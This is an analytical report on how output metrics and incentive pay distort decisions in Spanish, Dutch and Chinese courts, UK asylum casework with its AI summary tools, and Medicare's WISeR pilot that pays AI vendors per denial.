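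The second example illustrates Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of the unmeasured task and includes the number of hours that task displaces. Better averages would not solve this problem or stop a judge from picking the easy cases within a category, since a lesser civil claim earns her 4.25 points whether it takes two hours or ten.

Doménech Pascual concludes that his data suggest the rumors had some basis, and that Spain should not pay its judges this way. The first conclusion is suitably cautious, because a change in crime or in prosecutors' policy could also raise the share of investigations sent up for trial. The inequality above gives a narrower prediction, because *v* is high only for judges close to the threshold. If the bonus was distorting decisions, judges at 115 percent near the end of June or December should have sent up more doubtful cases than judges at 90 or 140 percent. That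 pattern would be hard to attribute to anything else.

The recommendation doesn't depend on such strong proof. A scheme that pays more for one outcome than another gives a defendant reason to doubt the judge's impartiality, even if the judge ignores the points.

### Two defeats in the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court ruled against the scheme in 2006. Contini and colleagues report that the court found the scheme breached judges' financial independence and considered the variable pay not objective, fair and transparent enough. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, says the court ruled against the 2003 law itself.

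The law's articles on the bonus and the pay cut, however, were still in the consolidated text last amended in October 2023. The court's administrative chamber hears challenges to the judicial council's acts (de Montalvo Jääskeläinen, 2008). According to Spanish legal commentary, a ruling annulled the council's regulation as unlawful but did not accept the constitutional objections. One ground was that the council had not measured working time rigorously.

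After consulting the judges' associations, the council brought the bonuses back in 2008. It relied on a different article of the same law, which allows special programs when courts have backlogs or other circumstances justify them. The new rules kept the 5 percent bonus for output above 120 percent, added a 3 percent bonus for output between 100 and 120 percent, and dropped the threat of a pay cut for output below 80 percent.

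Judges' output shifted with the thresholds. Compared with 2005, fewer judges in the first half of 2008 finished just above 120 percent, more finished just above 100 percent, and more fell below 80 percent. Total output fell slightly, while the council's costs rose by 0.7 percent. Removing the pay cut seems to have mattered, even though no judge had ever received one.

The Supreme Court ruled against the council again in February 2012, in a case brought by a judges' association, Foro Judicial Independiente. One reason was that the approved ranking of judges by output had no proper legal basis. The court also objected that the points covered "only the most easily observable and measurable" parts of a judge's work. The points left out the quality of decisions and whether they complied with the law.

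After two defeats in court, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial tried again to pay Spanish judges partly by results. Its *Acuerdo de 29 de noviembre de 2018* approved a new regulation on variable pay under the 2003 law.

### Dutch courts: the money goes to the court

The Netherlands also puts a standard time on each type of case, but it uses the result to fund whole courts. Contini and colleagues describe the system as it stood around 2013. Its workload model, called Lamicie, divided cases into 53 categories. In a 2005 version, a contested dismissal took 303 minutes of a judge's time and 205 of the staff's, while a rent case took 110 and 161. Outside researchers repeated the time surveys every three years. A court's budget was, in simplified form,

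$$\text{Budget} = \text{cases in each category} \times \text{minutes per case} \times \text{price per minute}$$

added up over the categories. The court then decided for itself how to spend the money, for example on clerks, software or part-time judges. If it exceeded its target by up to 5 percent, its funding for the next year rose by 70 percent of the value of the extra cases.

This weakens the link between a judge's decision and her own income. A Dutch judge who chooses the more lucrative route for a doubtful case earns nothing personally, and her court gains very little. The court's management assessed individual judges in regular interviews and could consider more than their output. But a court that handles a 303-minute case in 200 minutes still keeps the difference, so its managers have a reason to hurry everyone. Supervisors in the US immigration courts are in a similar position.

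The Dutch judiciary expected this pressure and built a separate quality system, RechtspraaQ, to counter it. Each court sets its own quality targets and reviews its progress every two years. Every four years, the court surveys litigants, lawyers and its own staff, and a committee of outsiders, which may include professors and prosecutors, visits it. The survey questions include whether hearings start on time and whether people can understand the decisions.

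The quality results are supposed to influence the price per minute that the justice minister sets, but nobody has specified how, and the price is negotiated. Contini and colleagues approve, arguing that efficiency and legal quality have no common unit and that a fixed formula connecting the two systems would be useless or even dangerous. They think people who have seen both sets of results should debate what to do.

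They argue more convincingly against the Spanish formula than for the Dutch alternative. They show that judges' output clustered around the Spanish thresholds, but offer no comparable figures on whether Dutch judgments stayed sound under output funding. Quality is also easy to ignore when money is short if its role is left undefined. RechtspraaQ mostly assesses how a court is run and how it treats people. The Dutch still rely mainly on appeals to catch errors of law, and appeals miss the errors that nobody contests.

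## Chinese courts: a composite index and rankings

Spain's Supreme Court objected that the judges' points covered only the most easily measured parts of their work. China's Supreme People's Court had tried to measure much more with its case quality index, which combined 31 indicators into a single figure. The court could use this figure to compare any two of the country's roughly 3,000 courts.

The Supreme People's Court wanted the index because it knew little about what local courts did. Local governments paid for these courts and influenced the choice of their presidents, so the presidents' reports were unreliable. According to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, the Supreme People's Court issued trial guidelines for the index in 2008 and a revised version in 2011 that applied nationally.

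### Thirty-one indicators in one figure

The indicators fell into three groups.

| Group | Some of its indicators |
|---|---|
| Fairness | First-instance judgments changed or sent back on appeal; final judgments changed later; quality of written judgments |
| Efficiency | Cases closed within the legal time limit; cases closed per judge |
| Effect | Cases settled by mediation; cases withdrawn; judgments obeyed voluntarily |

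The two heaviest weights, 19 and 21 percent, went to the first two fairness indicators, which both count corrected judgments. Provincial and intermediate courts could adjust the weights. Courts also used the indicators to score individual judges, and in some big cities a judge's bonus could be as large as her basic salary.

Only one fairness indicator, the quality of written judgments, concerned the content of judgments, and many courts paid it little attention. A 2010 grading scheme in Shaanxi province rewarded clear facts and correct law, but its most concrete rules were about format. A judgment lost points for having more than six typing errors or for leaving out the court's full name.

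The 2011 guidelines derived the index's "reasonable" and "warning" levels from the highest, lowest and average results in the country, so a court's standing depended on how other courts did rather than on a fixed pass mark. Provincial high courts often published league tables of the courts below them, although the Supreme People's Court had not officially endorsed the practice.

Internal newsletters from 2012 show that a busy court in a rich coastal city had 102 of its judgments, or 0.65 percent, changed or sent back by the court above it over 15 months. That was the worst rate in the city, and the lower court's leaders ordered a review of all 102 cases.

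### Turning cases away in December

The *clearance rate* is the number of cases a court closes divided by the number it accepts. Suppose a court has accepted 1,000 cases and will have closed 950 by the end of the year, for a rate of 95 percent. If it accepts 60 more in December and can't finish any of them in time, its rate falls to 89.6 percent, but it can keep its rate at 95 percent by turning them away. In many parts of China, people found it difficult to file a case after October.

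The Supreme People's Court officially admitted this practice in December 2014, when it told lower courts to stop avoiding new cases at the end of the year to protect their figures, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court overhauls judicial performance indicators*. The admission doesn't show how many people the courts had turned away.

The index's designers had already tried to fix this by replacing the clearance rate with the share of cases closed within the legal time limit, normally six months. A case filed in December would then not count against a court until the following June. The court still had to condemn the refusals in 2014, so the fix can't have worked everywhere.

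It also created a new problem, because judges may pause the clock for a good reason, such as waiting for a medical report, but the indicator ignored these pauses and treated all overdue cases alike. When the coastal court checked 200 of them, about 47 percent had a valid reason and the right paperwork. In another 47 percent, the judge had given a reason but skipped some of the procedure, and about 6 percent had a bad excuse.

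The court's newsletters listed overdue cases with the judges' names 12 times in the first half of 2012. By 31 May, the judges had closed 367 of the 387 overdue cases, or about 95 percent, compared with the province's goal of 90 percent. The newsletters don't describe how the judges closed them. In other courts, judges trying to end a difficult case visited stubborn litigants again and again, and some courts paid litigants extra compensation from their own funds.

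Courts in more than one city faced this pressure. Drawing on nearly 15 months of fieldwork in six cities, Kinkel and Hurst (2015) found in *The Judicial Cadre Evaluation System in China* that the index gave court leaders a reason to press their judges to resolve disputes as quickly as possible.

### Settlements on paper

Mediated and withdrawn cases both raised a court's score for effect, so judges had a reason to press parties to settle or drop their claims. A Chinese judge often mediates a dispute that she will decide if mediation fails, so the parties find her suggestions hard to refuse.

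In the coastal court's province, mediation had a weight of 12 percent and withdrawal only 5. When parties settle privately, the plaintiff usually withdraws the case. A newsletter therefore told judges to persuade these parties to record their settlement as a court mediation instead. Suppose a court with 1,000 cases relabels 100 of them in this way. Its mediation rate rises by 10 percentage points and its withdrawal rate falls by 10. If both rates enter the score at face value, the change is

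$$0.12 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.7 \text{ points}$$

The court gains 0.7 points although every dispute has ended exactly as it would have anyway.

A mediation under the standard procedure, which requires a panel, counted for more than one under the simplified procedure, which uses a single judge. Some courts therefore started cases under the simplified procedure and moved them to a panel when the parties were about to settle, so the panel had nothing left to decide.

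The newsletter is strong evidence that one court's leaders asked for the relabelling. Showing that the index made judges press unwilling parties to settle is much harder, because judges also had political reasons to do so. Chan (2016), in *An uphill battle*, describes the principle of *anjie shiliao*, under which a judge should end the underlying dispute as well as close the case. Judges still firmly believed in this principle when he wrote, more than a year after the rankings had ended. Local differences in the weights could help test the index's effect. If it drove settlements, mediation rates should have risen most where courts gave mediation the most weight.

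### Avoiding reversal

A judge who asks the appeal court for its view before ruling is unlikely to be reversed. The losing party can still appeal, but to a court that has already approved the result. The index's heavy weights on corrected judgments made these requests more attractive. But Chinese judges were consulting higher courts long before the index existed, so the practice alone does not show that the index had an effect. Measuring the effect would require counting such requests before and after 2008.

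The evidence for two other responses is better. Some judges paused the timing of a case because they expected an appeal whichever way they ruled. The coastal court's leaders also began to dispute whether the reversals were justified. They reviewed 16 judgments that the higher court had corrected in early 2012, and decided that eight had been satisfactory and only two unsatisfactory. They thought the higher court had returned one hit-and-run case merely to avoid trouble, because the defendant's sister had been sending letters to everyone.

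The leaders had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the higher court had an interest in finding mistakes. The index gave it credit for correcting lower-court judgments that had already become final, and took points from the lower court for the same corrections. This makes the higher court's appeal rulings weaker evidence that the lower court was wrong.

### Why the rankings ended and the scores stayed

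The national index score had risen almost every year since 2007, with a slight dip in 2014, but that December the Supreme People's Court cancelled the rankings. It kept the time limits required by law as targets and used the other indicators only as reference data. It made these changes because of its own fieldwork and criticism from lower courts, legislators, academics and lawyers.

When the court later built the successor system, it acknowledged that some courts had blindly chased high index values that had little to do with reality, as the criminal defence lawyers Huang and Xu (2026) point out in *或应对错案的办案人员多一点包容*. Qian (2017) argues in *案件質量評估制度的功能研究* that the index could never guide courts as its designers intended, and that in practice it strengthened administrative control over them.

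Local courts still had reasons to score performance after the rankings ended. In 2014 the courts handled 15.7 million cases, up 10.1 percent, and concluded about 13.8 million, up only 6.6 percent, according to China Daily's *SPC reports on progress of China's case registration and filing system* (2015). Court presidents had to answer for the difference. The law also required each court to appraise its judges and to base rewards, punishments and salary grades on the result. He Fan, a judge at the Supreme People's Court, welcomed the end of the rankings but noted that some local leaders were still pressing judges to work overtime to resolve cases.

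Four years later, rules from the Shandong High People's Court (2018) based judges' scores mainly on the number of cases they handled, adjusted for type and difficulty, but also on quality, efficiency and effect. The monthly baseline for 2019 was six closed cases, or five in February, for a total of 71 that year.

The Shandong court no longer ranked its judges, but each judge's bonus still depended on how much her colleagues produced. Each quarter, the court divided its bonus pool by the total points its judges had earned to set the value of one point. Suppose the pool was 1 million yuan and the judges earned 10,000 points. Each point would be worth 100 yuan, and a judge with 100 points would receive 10,000 yuan. If every judge then earned 25 percent more points and the pool stayed the same, each point would be worth 80 yuan and she would still receive 10,000 yuan.

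In November 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines with different indicators for judges at different levels of court, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Improves Performance Evaluation of Judges*. The clearance rate had come back into use in Beijing, and a judge there saw no fundamental difference from the old index because superiors were still pushing judges to close cases.

### Acceptable ranges

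The successor system began as a trial in 2023 and took full effect in January 2024. Under the old index, every extra point on a favorable indicator raised a court's total. The new system gives some indicators an acceptable range, and a court within that range has met the standard and gains nothing by going further. As long as nobody adds the results together, a court also cannot make up for a result outside one range by doing better on another indicator.

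A range suits a measure that can be too low or too high, such as the *case ratio*, the average number of court cases each dispute generates, including appeals and other later proceedings. *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* (Fan, 2024), a study of how Chinese courts manage their judges, gives the 2024 range as 1.41 to 1.54, so a hundred disputes should lead to between 141 and 154 cases. A much higher figure suggests that judgments are not settling disputes, while a much lower one could mean that judgments are persuasive or that courts are discouraging people from appealing.

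The rankings between courts did not return in 2024. Bao (2026), in a master's thesis, attributes this partly to each level of court habitually making the targets stricter for the level below. Fan describes a local court that did something very similar, setting itself a case ratio of 1.42 for 2023, close to the lower end of the range that applied nationally the next year. The court then gave each judge targets for how many of her first-instance cases ended without an appeal, how many led to requests for a retrial, and how many losing parties complied voluntarily. A judge who missed a target lost points in her annual appraisal and could not receive an honor.

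This took a measure that had an acceptable range for the court and made each judge push it in one direction. It may also influence a judge's decisions, because in a doubtful case she has a reason to favor a party who is far more likely to appeal than the other.

The strength of that reason depends on the penalty. A court official told Fan that the best and worst judges' pay differed by only about 1,000 yuan a year, and that judges often took turns receiving honors. That is a much weaker incentive than the bonuses in some big cities around 2012.

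In July 2026, after a two-month pilot, the Supreme People's Court cut the list from 16 indicators to 11 (*梳理问题 研判态势 优简指标 狠抓落实*, 2026). Courts will now also see averages for courts in similar conditions, and evaluators will compare courts in groups. This is fairer than comparing a city court full of complex commercial cases with a rural one. But courts can easily read an average as a ranking, and about half of them are likely to score worse than average.

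The court is also recalibrating the ranges to reflect improving results, which brings back the ratchet effect known from Soviet factories.

The Supreme People's Court has scored its own staff since June 2023. Its departments receive red or yellow warning lights each quarter, and lose points if, for example, they leave a request to see a case file unanswered for 15 days. People's Court Daily's *把政绩成色考准考实* (2026) reports that one division treats long-pending cases as a "hard indicator".

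### Has behavior changed?

Official figures have improved. At the end of September 2024, the number of lawsuits pending for more than a year was 58 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Huanqiu's *最高法:前三季度受理案件3597.3万件 增速放缓* (2024). In the first half of 2026, every indicator that has a range fell within it, the court reported in *上半年数据会商，抓显绩更重潜绩* (2026).

The second result is hard to interpret, because generous ranges would produce it as easily as good courts would. At the same meeting, an official pointed out an indicator that was inside its range but worse than the year before, and promised to look into it. That is sensible, since a steady decline can be a warning. Courts can also infer from it that being inside the range may not be enough.

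Mediation now often happens before a court formally accepts a case. In the first nine months of 2024, people brought 24.2 million civil and administrative disputes to the courts, and mediators settled 10.2 million of them, or 42 percent, at this stage. The number of new first-instance cases fell in the first half of 2026, which the Supreme People's Court partly credits to early dispute resolution. Many of the people who settled probably got what they wanted sooner, since the parties carried out about 96 percent of the settlements voluntarily. But a court can also lower its count of new cases by steering unwilling plaintiffs into mediation, much as courts once did by refusing cases in December. To distinguish willing from unwilling settlements, someone would have to ask the plaintiffs whether they had wanted a judgment.

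It is also hard to tell whether ending the rankings stopped the refusals. Soon afterward, the court reformed the registration of new cases, and its president insisted that courts should not reject petitions. Any fall in refusals could have come from the end of the rankings or from the registration reform. The index covered the whole country, so there are no unscored courts for comparison. Judges also answered to local politicians, so the index was not the only influence on them. Ye interviewed court staff in four localities and found that local courts still depended on the party and government at their own level, despite reforms meant to centralize their budgets and staffing.

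Corrected judgments still count against judges in their appraisals. Huang and Xu, both lawyers, draw on their own cases and conversations with judges and prosecutors to argue that this makes officials afraid to admit a mistake, so they push weak criminal cases through to a conviction. In 2025 the courts acquitted 294 people and let prosecutors withdraw charges against 1,235, while more than 1.4 million defendants received final sentences. These totals don't show how much of the low acquittal rate is due to fear of a bad appraisal rather than other causes.

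*明确如何追究司法责任 最高法发布条例* (Sun, 2026) summarizes the new rules on judges' liability that the Supreme People's Court published on 21 October 2026. The rules punish deliberate violations and gross negligence that has serious consequences. They also list situations in which a court may not punish a judge for a wrong decision merely because a judgment was later changed. But Fan distinguishes this kind of liability from the annual appraisal, where a judge can lose out without having broken any rule. A judge whom the new rules protect from punishment may therefore still lose points for the same reversal.

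## UK asylum decisions: backlog targets, quality checks and AI summaries

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports the output and quality of its asylum decisions separately, whereas China's old index combined them. In 2023 the Home Office's output figure more than doubled and its quality figure fell sharply.

Home Office caseworkers interview people who claim asylum and decide whether they need protection from persecution or serious harm. People they refuse can usually appeal to an independent tribunal. The state supports many of these people while they wait, which gives the department a strong financial reason to decide claims quickly. This support cost £4.0 billion in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025).

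### Counting stages and marking samples

The Home Office's *Migration transparency data* lists productivity, the number and age of waiting claims, and decision quality as separate measures. Productivity is the number of *stages* each caseworker completes in a month, where a stage is either an interview or a decision. Neal (2024), then the chief inspector of borders and immigration, describes in *An inspection of asylum casework* how managers set individual targets from March 2023. For each unit, they calculated

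$$\text{Weekly target} = \frac{\text{interviews allocated} + \text{decisions allocated}}{\text{caseworkers} \times \text{weeks allowed}}$$

Suppose a unit of 50 caseworkers has ten weeks to complete 1,000 interviews and 1,000 decisions. Each caseworker must then complete four interviews or decisions a week. If ministers want the work done in five weeks, the target rises to eight, even though each case takes just as long to decide.

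The count also doesn't reflect how difficult a case is. Junior staff who handled claims from nationalities that almost always get asylum had a target of seven cases a day. One could finish 12 or 13 on a day of mostly Eritrean claims, but no more than three Yemeni claims in a day. Consultants suggested giving each type of case a standard time, much as the Spanish and Dutch courts do. They told inspectors that the department ignored this advice because of political pressure to count decisions.

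Senior staff measure quality by marking a random sample of decisions. The target sample was 3.5 percent of decisions in 2023 and is now 2 percent. A later chief inspector's report, which has the same title as Neal's, gives the marking standard and the results for the main adult units (Tuckett, 2026).

| Score | Standard | April 2023 to March 2024 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
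| QS1 | Less than 20% minor errors | 35% | 39% |
| QS2 | 20% or more minor errors | 10% | 15% |
| QS3 | At least one significant error | 29% | 23% |
| QS4 | At least one fail error, outcome probably correct | 19% | 18% |
| QS5 | At least one fail error, and either the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding | 7% | 6% |

The Home Office counts the top two scores as satisfactory and wants at least 75 percent of decisions to reach them. The scale covers the reasoning as well as the outcome. A QS4 decision is probably right but contains an error so serious that the outcome "cannot necessarily be relied upon".

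Reviewers mark casework and procedure separately, and the *calculated score* is the worse of the two marks. Between November 2022 and October 2023, 60 percent of decisions were satisfactory on casework and 56 percent on procedure, but only 40 percent were satisfactory on both.

### The drive to clear old claims

In December 2022 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised to clear the *legacy backlog* (claims made before 28 June 2022) by the end of 2023. He also promised to double the number of caseworkers and triple their productivity. Productivity rose from 4.2 stages a month in December 2022 to 10 in October 2023, short of the target of 12. By the end of November 2023, the legacy backlog had fallen by 82 percent, to 18,366 claims.

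Meanwhile, newer claims built up, reaching about 91,000 by November. The government then announced that it had cleared the legacy backlog, although thousands of legacy claims were still open. The Jersey Evening Post reported that the statistics watchdog reprimanded the Home Office over the announcement. At the end of 2023, 128,786 people were still waiting for a first decision.

The share of sampled decisions that the Home Office rated satisfactory fell from 72 percent in 2022/23 to 52 percent in 2023/24, according to Asian Lite (2024), which republished an Observer report. Thoughts on Immigration's *A quick one from me on the stats*, a newsletter post, also gives 52 percent as the department's published figure. Tuckett's figure for that year is 45 percent, but it leaves out children's cases and those handled by some other teams. It is based on about 1,000 decisions, so its margin of error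 is about 3 points either way.

In October 2022 the Home Office changed how it measures quality, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction. In 2019 and 2020 its caseworkers met the 75 percent target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others, but by late 2025 the main units had missed it for more than two years.

The department also checked fewer decisions during the drive. It missed its 3.5 percent sampling target in every month from November 2022 to September 2023, when a senior manager said the rate was 1.67 percent. Another manager said the checks were on hold so that the specialists who did them could help new caseworkers.

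### Claims that ended without a decision

Caseworkers could also reduce the backlog without deciding a claim. If someone misses an interview or returns a form late, the Home Office can treat the claim as withdrawn. It counted these withdrawals as outcomes, and they made up 22 percent of all outcomes between June 2022 and October 2023. *Quick decisions on asylum ‘could come back to haunt’ the Home Office* (2024), by the think tank IPPR, reports more than 8,000 withdrawals in the last quarter of 2023. The Home Office had initiated three-quarters of them.

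An internal review in February 2023 examined 49 withdrawals of this kind and found 28 unsatisfactory. In four cases, staff had sent the interview invitation and the letter about missing the interview on the same day. Reviewers formally checked only one withdrawal between November 2022 and October 2023, so a wrongly withdrawn claim reduced the backlog with almost no risk of lowering the quality score. Managers told inspectors that many of the people whose claims were withdrawn would come back into the system.

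### More appeals and more refusals

Appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022/23 to more than 29,000 in 2023/24. This is weak evidence of worse decisions, because caseworkers were also refusing many more people. IPPR counted over 15,000 refusals in the last quarter of 2023, three times as many as in the previous quarter.

The success rate of appeals is more informative, although it covers only contested refusals. In late 2024, almost half of appeals succeeded. Between July and September 2025, the tribunal allowed 39 percent of the appeals it decided. Of all appeals concluded in that period, 37 percent ended because one side withdrew, and the Home Office doesn't publish the reasons. Some probably ended because the Home Office could no longer defend the refusal. When a Home Office unit reviewed some refusals before their hearings in 2024, 74 percent of those it withdrew were wrong or partly flawed.

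But a successful appeal doesn't always mean the caseworker was wrong. The National Audit Office points out that the time someone spends waiting can itself make an appeal more likely to succeed.

Faster decisions have also moved part of the queue to the tribunal. The number of claims waiting for a first decision later almost halved, from 124,802 to 64,426, while appeals waiting doubled to nearly 70,000, according to a Morning Star report on an analysis by the Migration Observatory, a research group. The National Audit Office concluded that faster processing had sometimes reduced quality and pushed problems elsewhere. It recommended that the government publish a balanced set of indicators for the whole system.

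### New staff, harder cases and older problems

The department had 2,500 caseworkers by September 2023, about half of them new. It estimates that a new caseworker takes seven months to become fully effective. To put them to work sooner, it split their nine-week course, training some people only to interview and others only to decide. Specialists also stopped checking all of a new caseworker's work after three good decisions instead of five. Tuckett adds that the department recruited more than 800 caseworkers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job requires, such as analyzing evidence.

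Inexperience probably explains much of the fall in quality. But the department recruited and trained people this way to meet the deadline, so inexperience was one way the target lowered quality.

The changing mix of cases is a better rival explanation. Managers fast-tracked the claims most likely to succeed, without an interview where possible, which left caseworkers with harder ones. Refusals also seem harder to write. In Tuckett's survey of caseworkers, 38 percent said their training had prepared them to write grants effectively, but only 26 percent said the same about refusals. The quality score could therefore have fallen even if everyone had worked as carefully as before.

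Some of the problems began before the drive. In an internal review dated August 2022, four months before Sunak's promise, only 10 of 23 decisions on Afghan claims were satisfactory. The sample was small and covered claims from only one country, but it suggests that the drive made an existing weakness worse.

The effect of time pressure is clearest in interviews. From March 2023, managers expected caseworkers to finish straightforward interviews in two hours, but in practice they applied the limit to nearly all interviews. Inspectors later found that some caseworkers had asked applicants to keep their answers short and had failed to explore important facts. Between October 2024 and June 2025, about 18 percent of completed interviews needed another one, compared with 2 percent in the 2021 inspection, when there was no time limit. If the department counts a repeat interview as a stage, a poor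 first interview that has to be repeated also raises its measured productivity.

Comparing the scores of experienced caseworkers on similar claims before and after March 2023 would help to separate these causes.

The Home Office said in its *Response to an inspection of asylum casework* (2024) that it had sped up processing "whilst maintaining the integrity of the system". It has since adopted a plan to improve quality. In the year to October 2025, 54 percent of sampled decisions were satisfactory, but the Home Office's own figure is 62 percent, and inspectors could not reconcile the two. The department raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main units was meeting its quality target. Of the 252 caseworkers who answered a question in Tuckett's survey that summer, 84 percent said senior managers put quantity first, and 2 percent said quality.

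### When a decision with a serious error counts as correct

In early 2026 the Home Office replaced its single quality figure with the share of decisions at each of its five scores. This gives readers more information, but the department now describes all decisions scored QS1 to QS4 as correct. By this definition, only 6 percent of the decisions it sampled in each of the past two years were incorrect. The accuracy rate at the Board of Veterans' Appeals also depended heavily on what counted as an error.

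Thoughts on Immigration calls 6 percent unrealistically low, given how many appeals succeed. The comparison is imperfect because the quality sample includes grants and unappealed refusals. Another internal check, in August and September 2025, gives more reason to doubt the figure. Senior casework staff sampled 47 grants of asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence to support a decision, so they were likely to be wrong. Tuckett cautions that this was a single, limited exercise. But it covered wrongful grants, which appeals would miss.

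### Two AI tools and the time they save

The Home Office has tried to save caseworkers time with two AI tools. One summarizes interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarizes the department's notes on conditions in an applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers with and without each tool.

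| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with and without the tool | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Surveyed users who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

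The 23 minutes saved are 32 percent of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. Caseworkers saved about 12 of the 37 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

These estimates are rough because the department chose units that were available and caseworkers logged their own times. The department doesn't report assigning the tools at random, so faster or keener caseworkers may have been more likely to get them.

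Specialists read every interview summary before caseworkers could use it, and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested only summaries that had passed a human check, and the 23 minutes exclude the specialists' time. Even so, 23 percent of survey respondents were not fully confident in the summaries, though that is only about six of 26 people. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, which made them harder to check.

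The Home Office checked the quality of the final decisions only briefly. Reviewers marked some decisions from each group and found that similar shares were "sustained", meaning they passed. The department did not publish how many decisions they reviewed or what shares passed. It also seems to have used a lenient standard, because in 2023 it counted decisions with a significant error as sustainable.

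Even if reviewers had marked every logged case, the pilots would have been too small to rule out real harm to decision quality. If about half the decisions passed, chance could produce a gap between the two groups of 11 percentage points in the summary pilot and 9 in the search pilot. A tool that lowered the pass rate from 52 percent to 45 percent could easily have gone unnoticed. The evidence is too weak to support the evaluation's conclusion that the summary tool "did not impact on decision quality".

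### A faster step and a wrong decision

The time an AI summary saves doesn't show whether the decision is right. Suppose a woman explains on page 40 of her interview transcript that the man threatening her is a police officer, and the summary leaves out his job. The caseworker concludes that the police can protect her and refuses the claim. The faulty summary may save as much time as a good one, and some of that time may be saved because the caseworker didn't reread page 40.

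The Home Office replies that the summaries don't replace any part of the process and that caseworkers can't decide a claim with the tool alone. Users described the summaries as a refresher, which would be fairly harmless if the caseworker had already read the whole transcript. But the logged minutes don't show whether caseworkers used the summary to recall the transcript or to avoid reading it.

The tools could also improve decisions. Lawyers and charities told Neal's inspectors about decisions based on out-of-date evidence, and a good search tool might help a hurried caseworker find the current note. Counting the minutes saved wouldn't measure that benefit either.

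The effect on output is also uncertain. At the October 2023 rate of 10 stages a month, one interview and one decision took a fifth of a caseworker's month, or about 30 working hours. If the two savings add up, they come to one hour, or about 3 percent of that time. Managers could let caseworkers use the hour to write better reasons, or raise the target.

### Objections and roll-out

The department's main defense is that there is always a "human in the loop". The caseworkers it interviewed said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people aren't always aware of what has influenced them.

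Critics doubt that the caseworker is enough of a safeguard. In March 2026, EIN, an immigration law news service, reported on a legal opinion obtained by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization. According to the opinion, both tools filter the evidence because they write new text for the caseworker. Applicants can't correct a faulty summary they don't know about, and SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* points out that nobody tells them when caseworkers use these tools. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns of further mistakes when the applicant's first language isn't English. This is a reasonable concern, and the pilots were too small to test for differences between most groups of applicants.

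Foxglove, a campaign group, wants the Home Office to halt the roll-out of the summary tool because the department had to discard 9 percent of the summaries. The department also refused to release its assessment of the tool's effects on equality, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. The discarded summaries show that the tool needs checking, but the specialists caught those faults before they could affect a decision. The number of faults they missed is more worrying, and nobody has published it.

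Every unit had the search tool by July 2025. In Tuckett's survey that summer, 38 percent of caseworkers had used it, but only 2 percent had used the summary tool. Inspectors found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters.

In November 2025 the Home Office minister Norris (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that the department planned to roll out the summary tool fully in the new year. In March 2026 Norris (2026) was still citing the 23 and 37 minutes from the 2024 pilots, and by April members of Parliament were asking how the department was monitoring the early use of both tools. The Home Office itself had recommended a full evaluation after deployment. In June, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) was still calling for published findings that outsiders had reviewed.

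The department already has most of what it needs for such an evaluation. It marked about 3,000 decisions from the main adult units in the year to October 2025. If it used a tool in a random half of cases and marked another 3,000 or so decisions, it could detect a difference of about 4 percentage points in the pass rate.

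## Medicare's WISeR model: paying AI vendors by denials, speed and accuracy

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have a disability, is testing a scheme called WISeR that pays AI companies for each treatment they refuse to cover. Slow or inaccurate decisions lower a company's quality score, but a low score can cut its payments by at most 10 percent.

The pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began on 1 January 2026 and will run until the end of 2031.

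### Permission before treatment

Under *prior authorization*, an insurer decides whether it will pay for a treatment before the doctor gives it. Private insurers use it widely. Traditional Medicare mostly pays the bills doctors send and audits some later. Because it pays for each service, a doctor who provides more services earns more.

The government had good reason to scrutinize some of those bills. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds, rose nearly 700 percent in two years, according to an inspector general's warning reported in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. The average cost per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF, a health research organization cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Skin substitutes made up 83 percent of Medicare's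 nationwide spending in 2024 on the 13 services WISeR covers, but the list also includes steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and a type of knee surgery.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose six vendors from 66 applicants and assigned each to one state. Cohere Health has Texas, Genzeon has New Jersey, Humata Health has Oklahoma, Innovaccer has Ohio, Virtix Health has Washington and Zyter has Arizona.

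A doctor in these states can ask the vendor for approval before treating a patient. The vendor checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules and should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. A doctor can also treat the patient without asking, but Medicare then holds the bill while the vendor reviews the records, and the doctor risks not getting paid.

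A clinician must review a request before the vendor can refuse it. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article by critics of the pilot, quotes Cohere as saying its technology is "never used to deny care" and only automates approvals. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the vendor's clinicians. A formal appeal is harder to get, because the doctor must first treat the patient without approval, bill Medicare and have the claim denied.

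### What a denial is worth

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a vendor that refuses a prior authorization request can earn

$$P = B \times (1 - d) \times 0.25 \times q$$

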